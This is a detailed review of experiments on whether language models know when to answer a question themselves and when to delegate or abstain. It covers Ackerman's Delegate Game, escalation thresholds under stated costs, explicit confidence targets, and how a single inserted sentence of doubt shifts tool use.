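A model without good access to its own confidence could still choose sensibly if it used surface cues well, but many models used them badly. For nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation, the model delegated more on the kind of question it was better at. Several models, for example, tended to delegate factual questions with a numerical answer, although their baseline accuracy on those was above average.

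The first round had produced similar cases. Sonnet 3.5 kept delegating questions whose answer was a person, though it answered them about as accurately as other questions. On GPQA, one model delegated more of the questions that people had rated difficult, though its own accuracy didn't vary with those ratings.

Together, the surface cues and the model's estimate of how well people would answer often predicted its choices at least as well as baseline correctness or entropy did. Ackerman describes this as a strong tendency to "play a part". A model trained on many accounts of people facing obscure questions may make the choice that would be natural for such a person, whether or not the model could answer correctly. For example, it may delegate a question about the exact running time of a song even when it has the answer stored.

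### Delegation bias

Nearly all the models delegated more when the teammate's record was better. How much more they delegated was unrelated to their size or general performance. But many models delegated too often, or not often enough, with every teammate.

For models without token probabilities, Ackerman measures this with the score based on right and wrong baseline answers, called teammate-weighted confidence:

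TWC = FPR × t − FNR × (1 − t)

FPR is the rate of unwise answers, and FNR is the rate of unnecessary delegations. A positive score is meant to show too little delegation, and a negative score too much delegation. The weights reflect the idea that a wrong answer is a clearer sign of overconfidence when the teammate was strong, and an unnecessary delegation is a clearer sign of underconfidence when the teammate was weak.

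The score of −0.06 for a perfect rule-follower in the ten-question example was calculated with both rates as shares of all ten questions. Ackerman defines them only as a "percentage of questions", and statisticians usually calculate the first as a share of baseline errors (4.3 in the example) and the second as a share of baseline successes (5.7). The score would then be (0.4/4.3) × 0.6 − (2.1/5.7) × 0.4 = −0.09.

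Under both definitions, the perfect decider looks slightly underconfident, while a model that unwisely answered one of the middling questions itself would score almost exactly zero and look unbiased. With a 10% teammate, the error goes the other way. A rule-follower answers everything and scores +0.04 if the rates are shares of all questions. So a small score on either side of zero isn't evidence of bias. The score also penalises a model that sensibly delegates because it can't tell the ten questions apart. Such a model should delegate all of them to the 60% teammate, but it would then score −0.23 under one definition and −0.40 under the other.

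The large biases in the game are harder to explain away. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated far too much, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered too many questions themselves. GPT-5, which Ackerman ran without its reasoning mode, had the strongest bias against delegating, and this bias may explain its weak correlations. OpenAI's models mostly leaned towards answering, but Google's two Flash models erred in opposite directions, so the bias doesn't consistently depend on the developer. The bias also varied with subject and format. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* reports that models tended to answer too many of the reasoning questions themselves, especially when they had to write out an answer instead of picking a letter.

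Models could produce the same pattern by misreading the teammate's record, but there are two pieces of evidence against this. Some models remained very hesitant to delegate even when the record showed 50 right answers out of 50, which is hard to misread. And in the version without a teammate, where the model could only answer or pass, the models that were too bold or too timid were mostly the same ones. Ackerman suggests that post-training has given some models traits that make them reluctant to delegate. An assistant that has learned to answer what people ask may treat delegation as a failure to do its job, though the game doesn't test this directly.

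### What the models wrote about their choices

Some models gave reasons when the prompt didn't require a one-letter reply. Claude Opus 4.1, which repeatedly made up a score for itself, counted the teammate's correct answers fairly accurately, giving 18 or 19 out of 50 when the true number was 20. But it didn't use the count consistently. In one explanation, it put both scores at 36%, added that it had no confident knowledge of the question, and chose to answer because delegating had no advantage. On a question about a solar eclipse, it chose to answer because of its supposed 64% record, then added that it could only make an educated guess. It was comparing two averages, one of them made up, and its doubt about the question didn't affect its choice.

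Grok 3's reasons were odder. With a teammate who had answered 5 of 50 questions correctly, it delegated one question to test the teammate's specific knowledge and another partly to give the teammate a chance to contribute. Neither reason fits the game, which rewards only right answers.

The answers that Grok 3 said it would have given are more informative. On a question where its baseline answer had a probability of 0.62, it gave the same answer again, the Turkish sports team Fenerbahçe Grundig. On another, where the probability was 0.29, it named a different person than before. Ackerman found more generally that on SimpleQA, the volunteered answers matched the baseline answers more often when the baseline probability was high. So in some trials Grok 3 could produce an answer it had some grounds to trust, and its mistake was to hand the question to a teammate who was nearly always wrong.

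### Introspection or learned knowledge

Ackerman concludes that models can, to a limited extent, detect an internal signal of confidence and act on it, because their choices are still linked to their baseline results after the controls. But the controls cover only broad topics such as sport or chemistry, and a model's gaps in knowledge may be much narrower.

Suppose post-training has repeatedly corrected a model for inventing release dates for video-game patches. The model may have learned that it is unreliable on such dates, just as it learned other facts. It would then have a good reason to delegate the Terraria question without assessing, when asked, whether it knows the answer. Ackerman concedes on the conference poster that the game cannot fully rule out such "post-trained meta-knowledge". The entropy results don't rule it out either, since a model's token probabilities will tend to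 be spread out on the topics where it has learned that it is unreliable.

The team's score doesn't depend on which kind of self-knowledge leads to a good choice, but the two kinds would fail in different cases. Learned knowledge of which topics the model is weak on can't distinguish a patch date the model knows from one it doesn't, and it would be of little use on a topic that never came up in training. An internal signal produced separately for each question could help in both cases.

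Comparing models with each other is one way to distinguish self-knowledge from general ideas about difficulty. If a model's confidence reflects self-knowledge, it should predict that model's results better than it predicts another model's. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this on 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model whether it could answer a question, then looked at the questions on which one model of a pair answered yes and the other no. If the answers reflected self-knowledge, the model that answered yes should have done better on those questions. It did only slightly better, and the advantage disappeared once they allowed for differences in the models' overall accuracy. On factual questions, the models seemed to share a single scale of difficulty and to differ mainly in how hard a question had to be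 before they answered no.

That nearly describes a model with a delegation bias and no knowledge of itself. But the result may not carry over to the game, because this study's questions had no teammate and no score, and Ackerman had found that stated confidence follows surface cues more closely than delegation choices do. The same comparison would be easy to run on the game's data, by testing whether Grok 3's choices follow its own errors more closely than they follow GPT-4o's errors. Ackerman's control for what college-educated people would know only partly substitutes for this test, because a question can be hard for people and easy for every large language model.

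*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises a more basic objection, based on two other designs that seemed to show introspection. In one, a model learns to predict labels that researchers have computed from its internal states. A simple classifier did just as well from the input text alone. In the other, a model has to notice when researchers have tampered with its internal states. Three open models couldn't reliably distinguish this tampering from a manipulation of the prompt, so they may only have been noticing that something was unusual.

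An equivalent check on the Delegate Game would train a program to predict a model's baseline entropy from the wording of the question, then test whether the model's choices still track the part of the entropy that the program can't predict. Singh and colleagues would not accept even a positive result as proof of introspection, because everything a language model produces depends on its internal states. They reserve the term for a separate process that monitors the one producing the output, and they argue that only evidence from inside the model can establish this, so no score in the game would be enough. Their definition is reasonable for a debate about self-awareness but stricter than delegation requires. A model would delegate well without any monitoring if its uncertainty about an answer directly made the letter T more likely.

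The first round included a check on whether an outside observer could have made the same choices. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the track record that Sonnet 3.5 had seen, including the marks for both Sonnet 3.5 and its teammate, and guessed whether Sonnet 3.5 would get each new question right. These guesses helped predict which questions Sonnet 3.5 delegated, so some of its choices rested on information in the prompt. But Sonnet 3.5's baseline results still predicted its choices after controlling for the guesses. This is probably the game's best evidence that a model has information an observer lacks, though it concerns a single model and the observer had only the prompt to go on. A comment on *Introspection in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a related test for models that reason in writing, under which a model has no private information worth worrying about if an observer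 can predict its final output from its reasoning.

A second game in Ackerman's paper suggests that self-knowledge, if models have it, is not one general ability. In the Second Chance Game, a model sees a baseline question again, learns that its earlier answer was wrong, and has to give a different one without being able to see the old one. To succeed, it has to anticipate what it would normally answer. Ackerman compares how often the answer changes in this game with how often it changes when the prompt says only that the earlier response was lost. For the best models, the increase was about half of what was possible. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers in ways that had no simpler explanation, such as added randomness, on both question sets. GPT-4.1 was thus among the best at anticipating its own answers, although it had been disappointing at judging when to delegate.

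### Newer models and the ceiling on GPQA

There appears to be no published run of the Delegate Game on a model released in 2026. The closest recent work is *Nudgeability* (Saxena and Upadhyay, 2026), which gave reasoning models a choice between answering and calling a tool. Just before the model finished reasoning, the researchers inserted a sentence expressing either confidence or doubt. Nine small and medium-sized open models delegated more after doubt than after confidence, by a median of 20.6 points. The changes had little to do with what the models could solve. In the median case, 42% of the changed decisions were right for the model's own ability, only 2 points more than if the changes had been random. The inserted sentence carried no information about the question, so an ideal model would have ignored it when it conflicted with what the model knew, but these models mostly did not.

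Running the original game on today's strongest models would be difficult because they make so few mistakes on GPQA, one of the game's two question collections. Uzwyshyn's *Benchmarking Agentic AI Synthesis* gives scores between 90.5% and 94.3% for four leading models in May 2026 on GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 GPQA questions. At 94%, a model would miss about 27 of Ackerman's 447 questions, which is very few for measuring a correlation with errors.

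The room for improving the team's score also shrinks. If a model with average accuracy p knew exactly which of its answers would be right and delegated all the others, it could add at most p(1 − p) to the better party's score, and only if the teammate were equally accurate. That is 25 points for a model at 50%, but less than 6 for a model at 94%. To match the 5.4 points that Sonnet 3.5 gained on GPQA, a model at 94% would need to predict almost perfectly which of its answers would be right. It would also need to estimate the teammate's accuracy more precisely than 50 questions allow, since 47 right answers out of 50 are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere between about 84% and 98%.

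The models in Ackerman's tests often scored well below their developers' figures, because they worked without optimised prompts or other aids. Demanding an immediate one-letter answer might bring newer models' scores back down to a level where the game can measure something, but it would also test the models without the reasoning they normally rely on. If they are allowed to reason first, their final token probabilities are a poor measure of their confidence, and Liu and colleagues cite work in which long reasoning improved a model's answers but made it worse at judging them. A better solution would be a set of questions hard enough that current models still get about half of them wrong when reasoning as usual.

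## Experiments in which accuracy or cost is stated outright

When the prompt states the relevant figures, a model doesn't have to count successes and failures in a track record. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's *Act or Escalate?* uses such a prompt, but reverses the usual arrangement by giving the likely accuracy of the model's own prediction instead of the teammate's. The teammate is a human who is right by definition, so the only reason not to escalate every decision is the effort it requires from that person.

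The four main datasets contain real data on whether hotel guests kept or cancelled a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd workers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. The stated accuracy comes from a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by features such as credit score.

In a typical loan scenario, an applicant wants $12,000 to consolidate debts and has a credit score of 712. The prompt adds a "signal", for example that 91% of applicants with scores above 700 got their loans. The model gives a one-sentence reason and predicts approval or rejection. In a second message, it sees its prediction again and chooses to implement it or escalate to the human.

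The model has about a 91% chance of being right if it predicted approval but only about 9% if it predicted rejection, so the stated figure describes its accuracy only when it predicts approval. The figure is also the same for every applicant in the group. The experiment therefore tests how a model uses a stated probability, and can't show whether it recognises which individual predictions it will get wrong.

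### Implicit thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran eight models, two from each of four families, on 250 scenarios per condition. Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, though for several the decline was uneven. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and defined the model's "implicit threshold" as the accuracy at which the line crosses 50%.

The prompt gave no costs in these runs, so no threshold was wrong in itself. But the threshold formula can be turned round to find how many times worse than an escalation an error would have to be for each threshold to be the best one:

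| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

The values over 100% are extrapolations. For these two models, the fitted escalation rate is still above 50% at a stated accuracy of 100%, so the line reaches 50% only at an impossible accuracy. If escalating has any cost, no cost ratio justifies escalating that often when accuracy is 100%. A straight line may also fit such models badly, so the exact values mean little.

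Model size doesn't explain the differences. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. The models also responded to more than the stated number. On an additional set of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, six models escalated 68% to 98% of the time with the signal and about as often without it.

### Self-estimated accuracy

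The same curves give an indirect estimate of a model's confidence in its own answers. Suppose a model escalates 40% of the time both when it gets no signal and when the stated accuracy is 85%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju infer that, without a signal, it acts as if its accuracy were 85%. If it actually gets 76% right, it is overconfident by 9 percentage points.

By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 model-condition pairs (66%). The average self-estimate ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral, although all eight models were right 75% to 80% of the time. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with a self-estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some Wikipedia comments.

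The inference assumes that the signal affects escalation only through the accuracy it conveys. But a model might escalate less often just because the signal gives it a reason to cite. The method is also less reliable where a model's curve is nearly flat, because a small change in the escalation rate implies a large change in inferred accuracy. The 66% is better evidence of a general tendency towards overconfidence than of the size of any one model's error.

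The models' confidence and caution were largely separate. Mixtral had the highest self-estimate and one of the highest thresholds, so it escalated often even though it acted as if it were nearly always right. Someone who saw only its escalation rate might have thought it was unsure.

### Stating a cost

To test whether models can adjust their thresholds, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added one sentence to the escalation prompt: "Implementing a wrong answer costs 4× more than escalating." At that ratio, the model should escalate whenever its accuracy is below 75%. For the loan applicant, implementing has an expected cost of 0.09 × 4 = 0.36 escalations, so the model should go ahead. They tried the sentence with and without extra reasoning before the reply, and counted how often two models made the right choice:

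| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost sentence only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, neither reasoning nor the cost sentence helped much alone, but together they added 16.8 points. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju conclude that reasoning lets the model use the cost information, while the cost sentence gives it a reason to escalate. This explanation fits Qwen3.5-9B well but GPT-5-mini less well, since GPT-5-mini's separate gains of 11.1 and 8.5 points add up to 19.6, close to the 22.4 it gained from both together. GPT-5-mini may have benefited from the cost sentence alone because its lowest reasoning setting still allows some reasoning.

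The baseline scores need careful interpretation because a model can't determine that 75% is the right threshold without being given the cost ratio. More importantly, both models started with thresholds far below 75%, so both needed to escalate more. Any warning that errors are serious might have pushed them in the right direction, even if they calculated nothing from the number 4. GPT-5-nano would have been a stricter test because its threshold was 91%, so it needed to escalate less. If the warning had merely made it more cautious, its threshold would have moved further from 75%.

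### A free expert who is always right

Saxena and Upadhyay also tested their nine open models at the opposite extreme, where asking costs nothing and the teammate never errs. A model can then never do better by answering than by delegating. They offered each model a tool called "ask_expert" and described it as returning a correct worked answer. The models still answered between 19% and 96% of the problems themselves.

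Much of that range comes from the type of problem. On MuSiQue, where the model has to combine two facts from passages in the prompt, the models kept 64% to 96%. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions need several steps of background knowledge, eight of the nine models kept 19% to 44%, and Gemma4-31B kept 79%.

Keeping a problem does no harm if the model solves it. The models had solved most of the problems they kept when working unaided, but had failed between 11% and 45% of them. The worst case was the small Gemma4-E2B on MuSiQue, which kept 83.5% of the problems and had failed 45.1% of those. If it had repeated its unaided answers, it would have got about 38% of all the problems wrong, even though a perfect expert was available for free.

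Overconfidence probably accounts for some of this, since a model that is certain of a wrong answer has no reason to ask. But it can't explain why the models delegated more to the perfect expert than to the study's ordinary tools (a web search for StrategyQA and a passage finder for MuSiQue) in only 8 of 18 pairings of model and task. On StrategyQA, Qwen3-14B delegated 20.2 points less to the expert than to web search, so it must have sent many questions to a fallible search engine that it would not send to an infallible expert. If it had been certain of its answers to those questions, it would not have sent them to either.

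Disbelief fits that result better. Language models are trained on text about many tools and experts, none of them infallible, so they might reasonably discount a claim of perfection in a tool description. Ackerman found a similar reluctance when the teammate had answered 50 out of 50 questions correctly, though in that case the model had evidence of the teammate's accuracy and not just a claim.

Habit is also consistent with this result, and it more easily explains the difference between the two tasks. All nine models were more accurate unaided on StrategyQA than on MuSiQue, yet all nine asked the expert more often on StrategyQA. Qwen3-32B solved 82% of the StrategyQA questions alone but answered only 19% without asking the expert. On MuSiQue, it solved 66% alone and answered 88% without asking. A model trained to answer from text in front of it and to search when there is none would behave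 this way. The study's standard prompt may have encouraged this, because it instructs the model to solve the problem and lets it decide whether to use the tool, without setting a score to maximise.

Habit alone cannot explain these choices, however. In all 18 pairings, the models asked the expert more often about problems they had failed than about ones they had solved. The median difference was 10.2 points, compared with 5.4 for the ordinary tools. The models' choices therefore reflected some information about their own weaknesses, and slightly more of it when the expert was perfect.

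### When asking is certain to lose points

A stronger test varies the teammate's stated accuracy and the cost together. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models 2,291 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. According to the prompt, an expert was right 60%, 80% or 95% of the time. Consulting the expert carried a fixed fee plus a charge for waiting. A right answer earned one point whether it came from the model or the expert. With reasoning turned off, the model replied with a digit from 1 to 4 to answer or 5 to consult the expert.

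To work out the best choice, You and colleagues had each model answer the same questions without an expert and calibrated its token probabilities on separate questions. If the expert is 80% accurate and the charge for asking is 0.1, for example, a model should ask only if its own chance of being right is below 70%.

When asking the expert was free, raising its stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased the asking rate by 42 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. In Ackerman's game, by contrast, nearly all the models delegated more to a teammate with a better record. The two studies used very different models, so the contrast doesn't prove that showing a list of marks works better than stating a number.

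At the highest waiting charge, 1.5 points, a model that asked the expert scored −0.5 even if the expert was right, while a model that gave its own wrong answer scored zero. All seven models still asked, at rates from 20.8% to 94.1%. Neither doubt about the expert nor doubt about their own answers can explain this, because even a wrong answer of their own scored higher than a correct one from the expert.

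In a separate test without knowledge questions, six of the seven models reported the expert's stated accuracy correctly every time, and all seven almost always picked the larger of two numbers. When they had to combine accuracy and cost to choose the better action, they were right on only 58.5% to 69% of trials, where always choosing the same action would have scored 50%. When they were given the two expected scores, they were right on 83.4% to 99.7%. The difficulty seems to be in combining the figures, and Qwen3.5-9B may have needed extra reasoning to do that.

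The accuracy of three models' own answers fell by 5.6 to 35.6 points when You and colleagues worked out the expected scores for them and put these into prompts with real science questions. In most cases, this drop cancelled any benefit from better choices.

Although the models didn't weigh their own chance of error against the stated terms, they did tend to ask about the questions they were more likely to get wrong. With no waiting charge, they asked about 38% to 98% of the questions in the tenth where they were least confident, compared with 0% to 52% in the tenth where they were most confident.

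You et al. chose these seven small models partly because they asked neither almost always nor almost never when an 80% expert was free. A broader check covered 46 models from nine developers. At the highest charge, 28 models clearly asked more than 5% of the time, including 16 that clearly asked more than half the time. The other 18 asked rarely or too seldom to be sure, so the failure is common but not universal. The reply format varied between models in this check, so comparisons between individual models are unreliable.

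You et al. also had a simple program, instead of the model, choose between the model's answer and an expert's. Eight models answered trivia questions, with the larger Qwen3-32B as a real expert whose accuracy the prompt gave as 64%. The program compared each model's calibrated confidence with the expected score from asking the expert and picked which stored answer to use. It earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models did when they made the choice themselves.

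Most of that gain came from accounting for the costs, and little came from predicting which questions a model would get wrong. A version of the program that used only each model's average accuracy, and so made the same choice for every question under the same terms, did just as well. In half the conditions, the costs were so high that one choice was best for nearly every question.

### Explicit confidence targets

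An experimenter can also leave out the teammate and state the threshold itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests tell a model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. Answering is worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive exactly when p is above t. An equivalent scheme gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. Abstaining then earns what a free teammate with accuracy t would earn on average, so following a confidence target takes the same comparison as a delegate-or-answer task.

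Other studies state the points and leave the model to work out the threshold. The prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) gives +1 for a right answer, +0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, which implies a threshold of 70%. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining scores zero, so the threshold is λ/(1 + λ). *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) instead gives the model the threshold and scales the points to match. With a threshold of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 points and a wrong answer loses 0.85.

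GPT-4o responded to such targets, but not accurately. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the researchers told it to answer only if it was more than T% confident and otherwise to seek the advice of an "oracle" model. They varied T from 0 to 100. GPT-4o asked more as T rose, and both T and its earlier confidence influenced the choice about equally. Leaving aside a small effect of question difficulty, the target at which it was equally likely to ask or answer was roughly

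T = 1.8 × confidence − 97.6

with both in per cent. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o should have switched at a target of 80%, but it switched at about 46%. Even at full confidence, the formula gives only 82%. Some of this caution may be sensible, because the prompt offers an all-knowing adviser at no charge, and a model that also aims for right answers has reason to ask more often than the instruction requires.

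Given the same prompt, Gemma 3 27B asked less than 5% of the time until the target reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases of it and kept one under which the model always asked at a target of 100%. They had therefore selected for part of the compliance they later measured.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) distinguishes how often models abstain from whether they adjust to the target. The main test used 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a target of 75%, they abstained on 20% of short factual questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the target from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

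Models that abstained 93% of the time at the lowest target had little room to abstain more, but four others that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions increased their abstention rate by at most 3.4 points. Individual decisions were also inconsistent. Without the added line, the 12 versions declined an average of 13.5% of the questions at one target but answered them at a stricter one. No fixed estimate of the chance of being right could justify both choices, though random variation or a change in the estimate could produce some of the reversals.

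The models' poor knowledge of their own chances doesn't fully explain these results. Moon also showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it under a stated target. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. The larger Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 scored 0.46 and 0.31, but their abstention on ordinary questions rose by only about 3 points between the lowest and highest targets. Training models on varied targets doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier method that did this but left the rate of false answers largely unchanged across targets.

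Stronger models do somewhat better. Moon cites a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the target rose, but at targets of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than if they had abstained on every question. Moon also describes work by Wu and colleagues in which frontier models chose better when they faced the decision on its own, or when the task had separate steps for answering, estimating confidence and calculating expected value. *Act or Escalate?* likewise asked models to predict first and then decide, and they did best when they could also reason about a stated cost.

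## Experiments that change the prompt and keep the question

Whether a model should delegate a question depends on its own chance of being right, the teammate's accuracy and the payoffs. If a new prompt changes neither these nor what the model can learn about them, the model should choose as it did before. If the new prompt adds relevant information or changes the payoffs, some choices should change. Both kinds of prompt change have often shifted the delegation rate a lot but done much less to improve which questions the model delegates.

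Ackerman ran several versions of the Delegate Game, which call for different responses from a sensible model:

| Version | What changes | Should the model choose differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers instead of lettered options | Its own probability, because a guess is less likely to be right | Yes |
| Marks on its own earlier answers | What it knows about its accuracy | Yes, if the marks are informative |
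| A pass option in place of the teammate | The threshold, which is now always 50% | Yes |
| A decision before any answer | The order of the output | No |
| A new random draw of questions | The record and the questions in the game | Its choices should follow its errors as closely as before |

### Lettered options and written answers

A multiple-choice question contains the right answer, so a model only has to recognise it. Early results suggested that this mattered a lot, because models chose well on GPQA's multiple-choice science questions and badly on SimpleQA's short factual ones. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, the second interim report, tested this by swapping the two collections' formats. Several models that had gained no accuracy on the factual questions gained some when they could pick from four options. When they had to write out answers to the science questions, the gains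 shrank substantially. Most models seemed able to judge their confidence only when the right answer was among the options shown.

That conclusion depends on the measure. The gain is a model's accuracy on the questions it keeps minus its baseline accuracy on all of them, so it changes with the number of questions the model keeps. In the ten-question example, suppose that writing out answers leads a model to keep the three middling questions as well as the four easy ones, though its chance of answering each question correctly and its ranking of the questions don't change. Its accuracy on the kept questions falls from 90% to 73%, which cuts its gain from 33 points to 16. The correlation between its choices and its baseline results, φ, falls only from 0.54 to 0.49.

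The gain counts the answers a model gives during the game, while φ uses only its baseline answers. If a model keeps a question it answered correctly at baseline and then gets it wrong in the game, its gain falls, but φ still counts the choice as a good one. Such changes lowered the gains most on the short factual questions.

With the correlation, most of the difference between formats disappeared, and the final analysis of 17 models found no significant effect of format (P = 0.08). If format made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 8% of the time. Format may still have a modest effect, but there is no longer good evidence that models need to see the right answer before they can judge whether they know it.

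The delegation rate should change with the format. Models averaged 48% on the multiple-choice sets and about 23% on the written ones. A model that has narrowed a question to two of four options has a 50% chance of picking the right letter, so it should keep the question if its teammate is 40% accurate. The same model might have only a 10% chance of producing the answer without the options, and should then delegate. Models nevertheless kept too many of the written science questions. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* suggests this is because many models are overconfident by default, and a list of options gives them a strong signal that they don't know the answer. An unfamiliar name in a factual question might have the same effect. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

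### Showing a model its own marks

In the first round, Ackerman also tried the variant that shows a model which of its earlier answers were right. Most models had gained little on SimpleQA without this information, and they gained much more with it.

The marks help a model decide when to delegate. A model that got 10 of 50 earlier questions right, while its teammate got 30, should delegate unless it has some reason to trust its answer. If most of its right answers were about geography, it might answer the next geography question itself. But anyone who read the prompt could make the same choices, so choosing better when the marks are shown isn't good evidence of self-knowledge. The marks came up repeatedly in the models' explanations.

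A model that kept questions at random would get about the same share right as in the baseline test, so being told its average accuracy would not by itself produce a gain. The marks must have either helped the models tell questions apart, for instance by topic, or changed how many they kept. A model shown that it has done badly may keep only its safest questions, which raises the gain even if it ranks the questions no better than before.

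In that round, the link between Sonnet 3.5's baseline results on SimpleQA and its choices survived the controls for surface cues only when the model could see its own marks. The marks might have led it to use its confidence more, or given it cues that the controls missed. The second interim report found the link without the marks too, so the marks can't be essential.

### Passing, rating and deciding first

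Replacing the teammate with a pass option changes the best choice for many questions. A model with a 30% chance of being right should answer if its teammate is 10% accurate, but with a pass option it should pass if the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one. A difference in how often models passed and delegated would therefore reveal little, so Ackerman looked at which measures best separated the questions a model answered from those it passed on or delegated.

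The model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer was a better predictor of whether it answered in the pass game than in the Delegate Game (AUROC 0.07 higher, P = 0.005). Baseline entropy was a slightly better predictor in the Delegate Game (AUROC 0.036 higher), but this difference narrowly missed significance (P = 0.057). This is fairly good evidence that the teammate makes models rely less on general difficulty, and weaker evidence that it makes them rely more on their own uncertainty.

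The confidence ratings mostly followed surface cues more closely than the delegation choices did. They came from a prompt with no teammate, track record, score or decision to make, and any of these differences could have been responsible. The pass game keeps the decision and the score, so its results suggest that the missing teammate and track record were at least part of the reason.

The two-step version, in which a model decides whether to delegate before it answers, checks whether the format affects the results. Delegation was less strongly linked to baseline entropy in this version, so part of the original effect may come from the delegation letter competing with the answers. Ackerman concedes that the two-step instructions are slightly awkward and may have confused the models.

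Ackerman ran this check on models that had already shown the effect in the ordinary game. Some of them probably showed it partly by luck, so a second run would tend to give weaker results even with the same prompt.

For the last check, Ackerman reran the game for selected models and question sets with new random draws of questions. The results stayed within the original margins of error. The more capable models again scored well above chance, and the less capable ones did little or no better than chance. The main findings are therefore unlikely to come from a lucky selection of questions. The check can't isolate the effect of the track record, because each draw changed both the 50 earlier questions and the game questions.

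### Adding one sentence of confidence or doubt

Saxena and Upadhyay made a much smaller change, inserting one sentence into the model's reasoning. They let a model reason about a problem with a tool available and saved what it wrote. They then cut the text just before the reasoning ended and added either "I feel confident in my answer." or "I do not feel confident in my answer." The model continued from there and could reason further before it answered or called the tool. The problem, instructions and preceding reasoning were identical in both cases, so any difference between the two choices comes from the added sentence.

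In one example, a Qwen3 model considered whether Gandhi had watched the television show *Bonanza*. It correctly recalled that Gandhi died in 1948 and that the show began in 1959, and concluded that he had not, though it also considered searching to confirm the dates. After the sentence of doubt, it called the search tool to look up both dates.

Saxena and Upadhyay measure two things. Sensitivity is the difference the sentence makes to the delegation rate:

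S = delegation rate after doubt − delegation rate after confidence

Targeting is whether the sentence changes the right choices. They compare each choice with the one the model made when nobody interrupted it. A switch is well targeted if the model moves to the tool on a problem it had failed unaided, or moves to answering on a problem it had solved unaided. The targeting lift is then

L = share of switches that are well targeted − share expected if the same number of switches fell at random

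The random share depends on how many problems a switch could improve. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems alone. With the tool on offer and no added sentence, it answers 80 problems, 50 of which it can solve, and delegates 20, of which it can solve 10. The added sentences have these effects:

| Sentence | Switches | Well targeted | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 20 of the 80 it had answered | 9 | 20 × 30/80 = 7.5 |
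| Confidence | 5 of the 20 it had delegated | 3 | 5 × 10/20 = 2.5 |
| Total | 25 | 12 (48%) | 10 (40%) |

The model delegates 40 problems after doubt and 15 after confidence, so its sensitivity is 25 points. Of its switches, 48% were well targeted, compared with the 40% expected from random switching, so its lift is 8 points.

A model that always obeyed the sentence would have a sensitivity of 100 points and a lift of zero, because it would switch on every problem without selecting among them. A model that used the sentence well would act on doubt only for problems it can't solve, which would give it a moderate sensitivity and a large lift.

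### Large swings and weak selection

The figures given earlier for the nine open models are medians of these two measures: a sensitivity of 20.6 points and a lift of only 2. Doubt led to more delegation than confidence in all 18 pairings of model and task. Saxena and Upadhyay also tested two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, through outside providers and with fewer problems. Their sensitivity ranged from 53 to 70 points, but their lift was no better:

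| Model and task | Sensitivity (points) | Well-targeted switches | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue | 14.0 | 58.2% | +18.8 |
| Gemma4-31B, StrategyQA | 17.3 | 44.1% | +11.1 |
| Gemma4-E2B, MuSiQue | 24.2 | 36.9% | −7.9 |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 66.5 | 29.1% | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MuSiQue | 66.8 | 28.7% | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, StrategyQA | 70.0 | 47.7% | −1.1 |
| MiniMax-M3, MuSiQue | 66.4 | 27.1% | +1.2 |
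| MiniMax-M3, StrategyQA | 53.0 | 30.4% | −0.1 |

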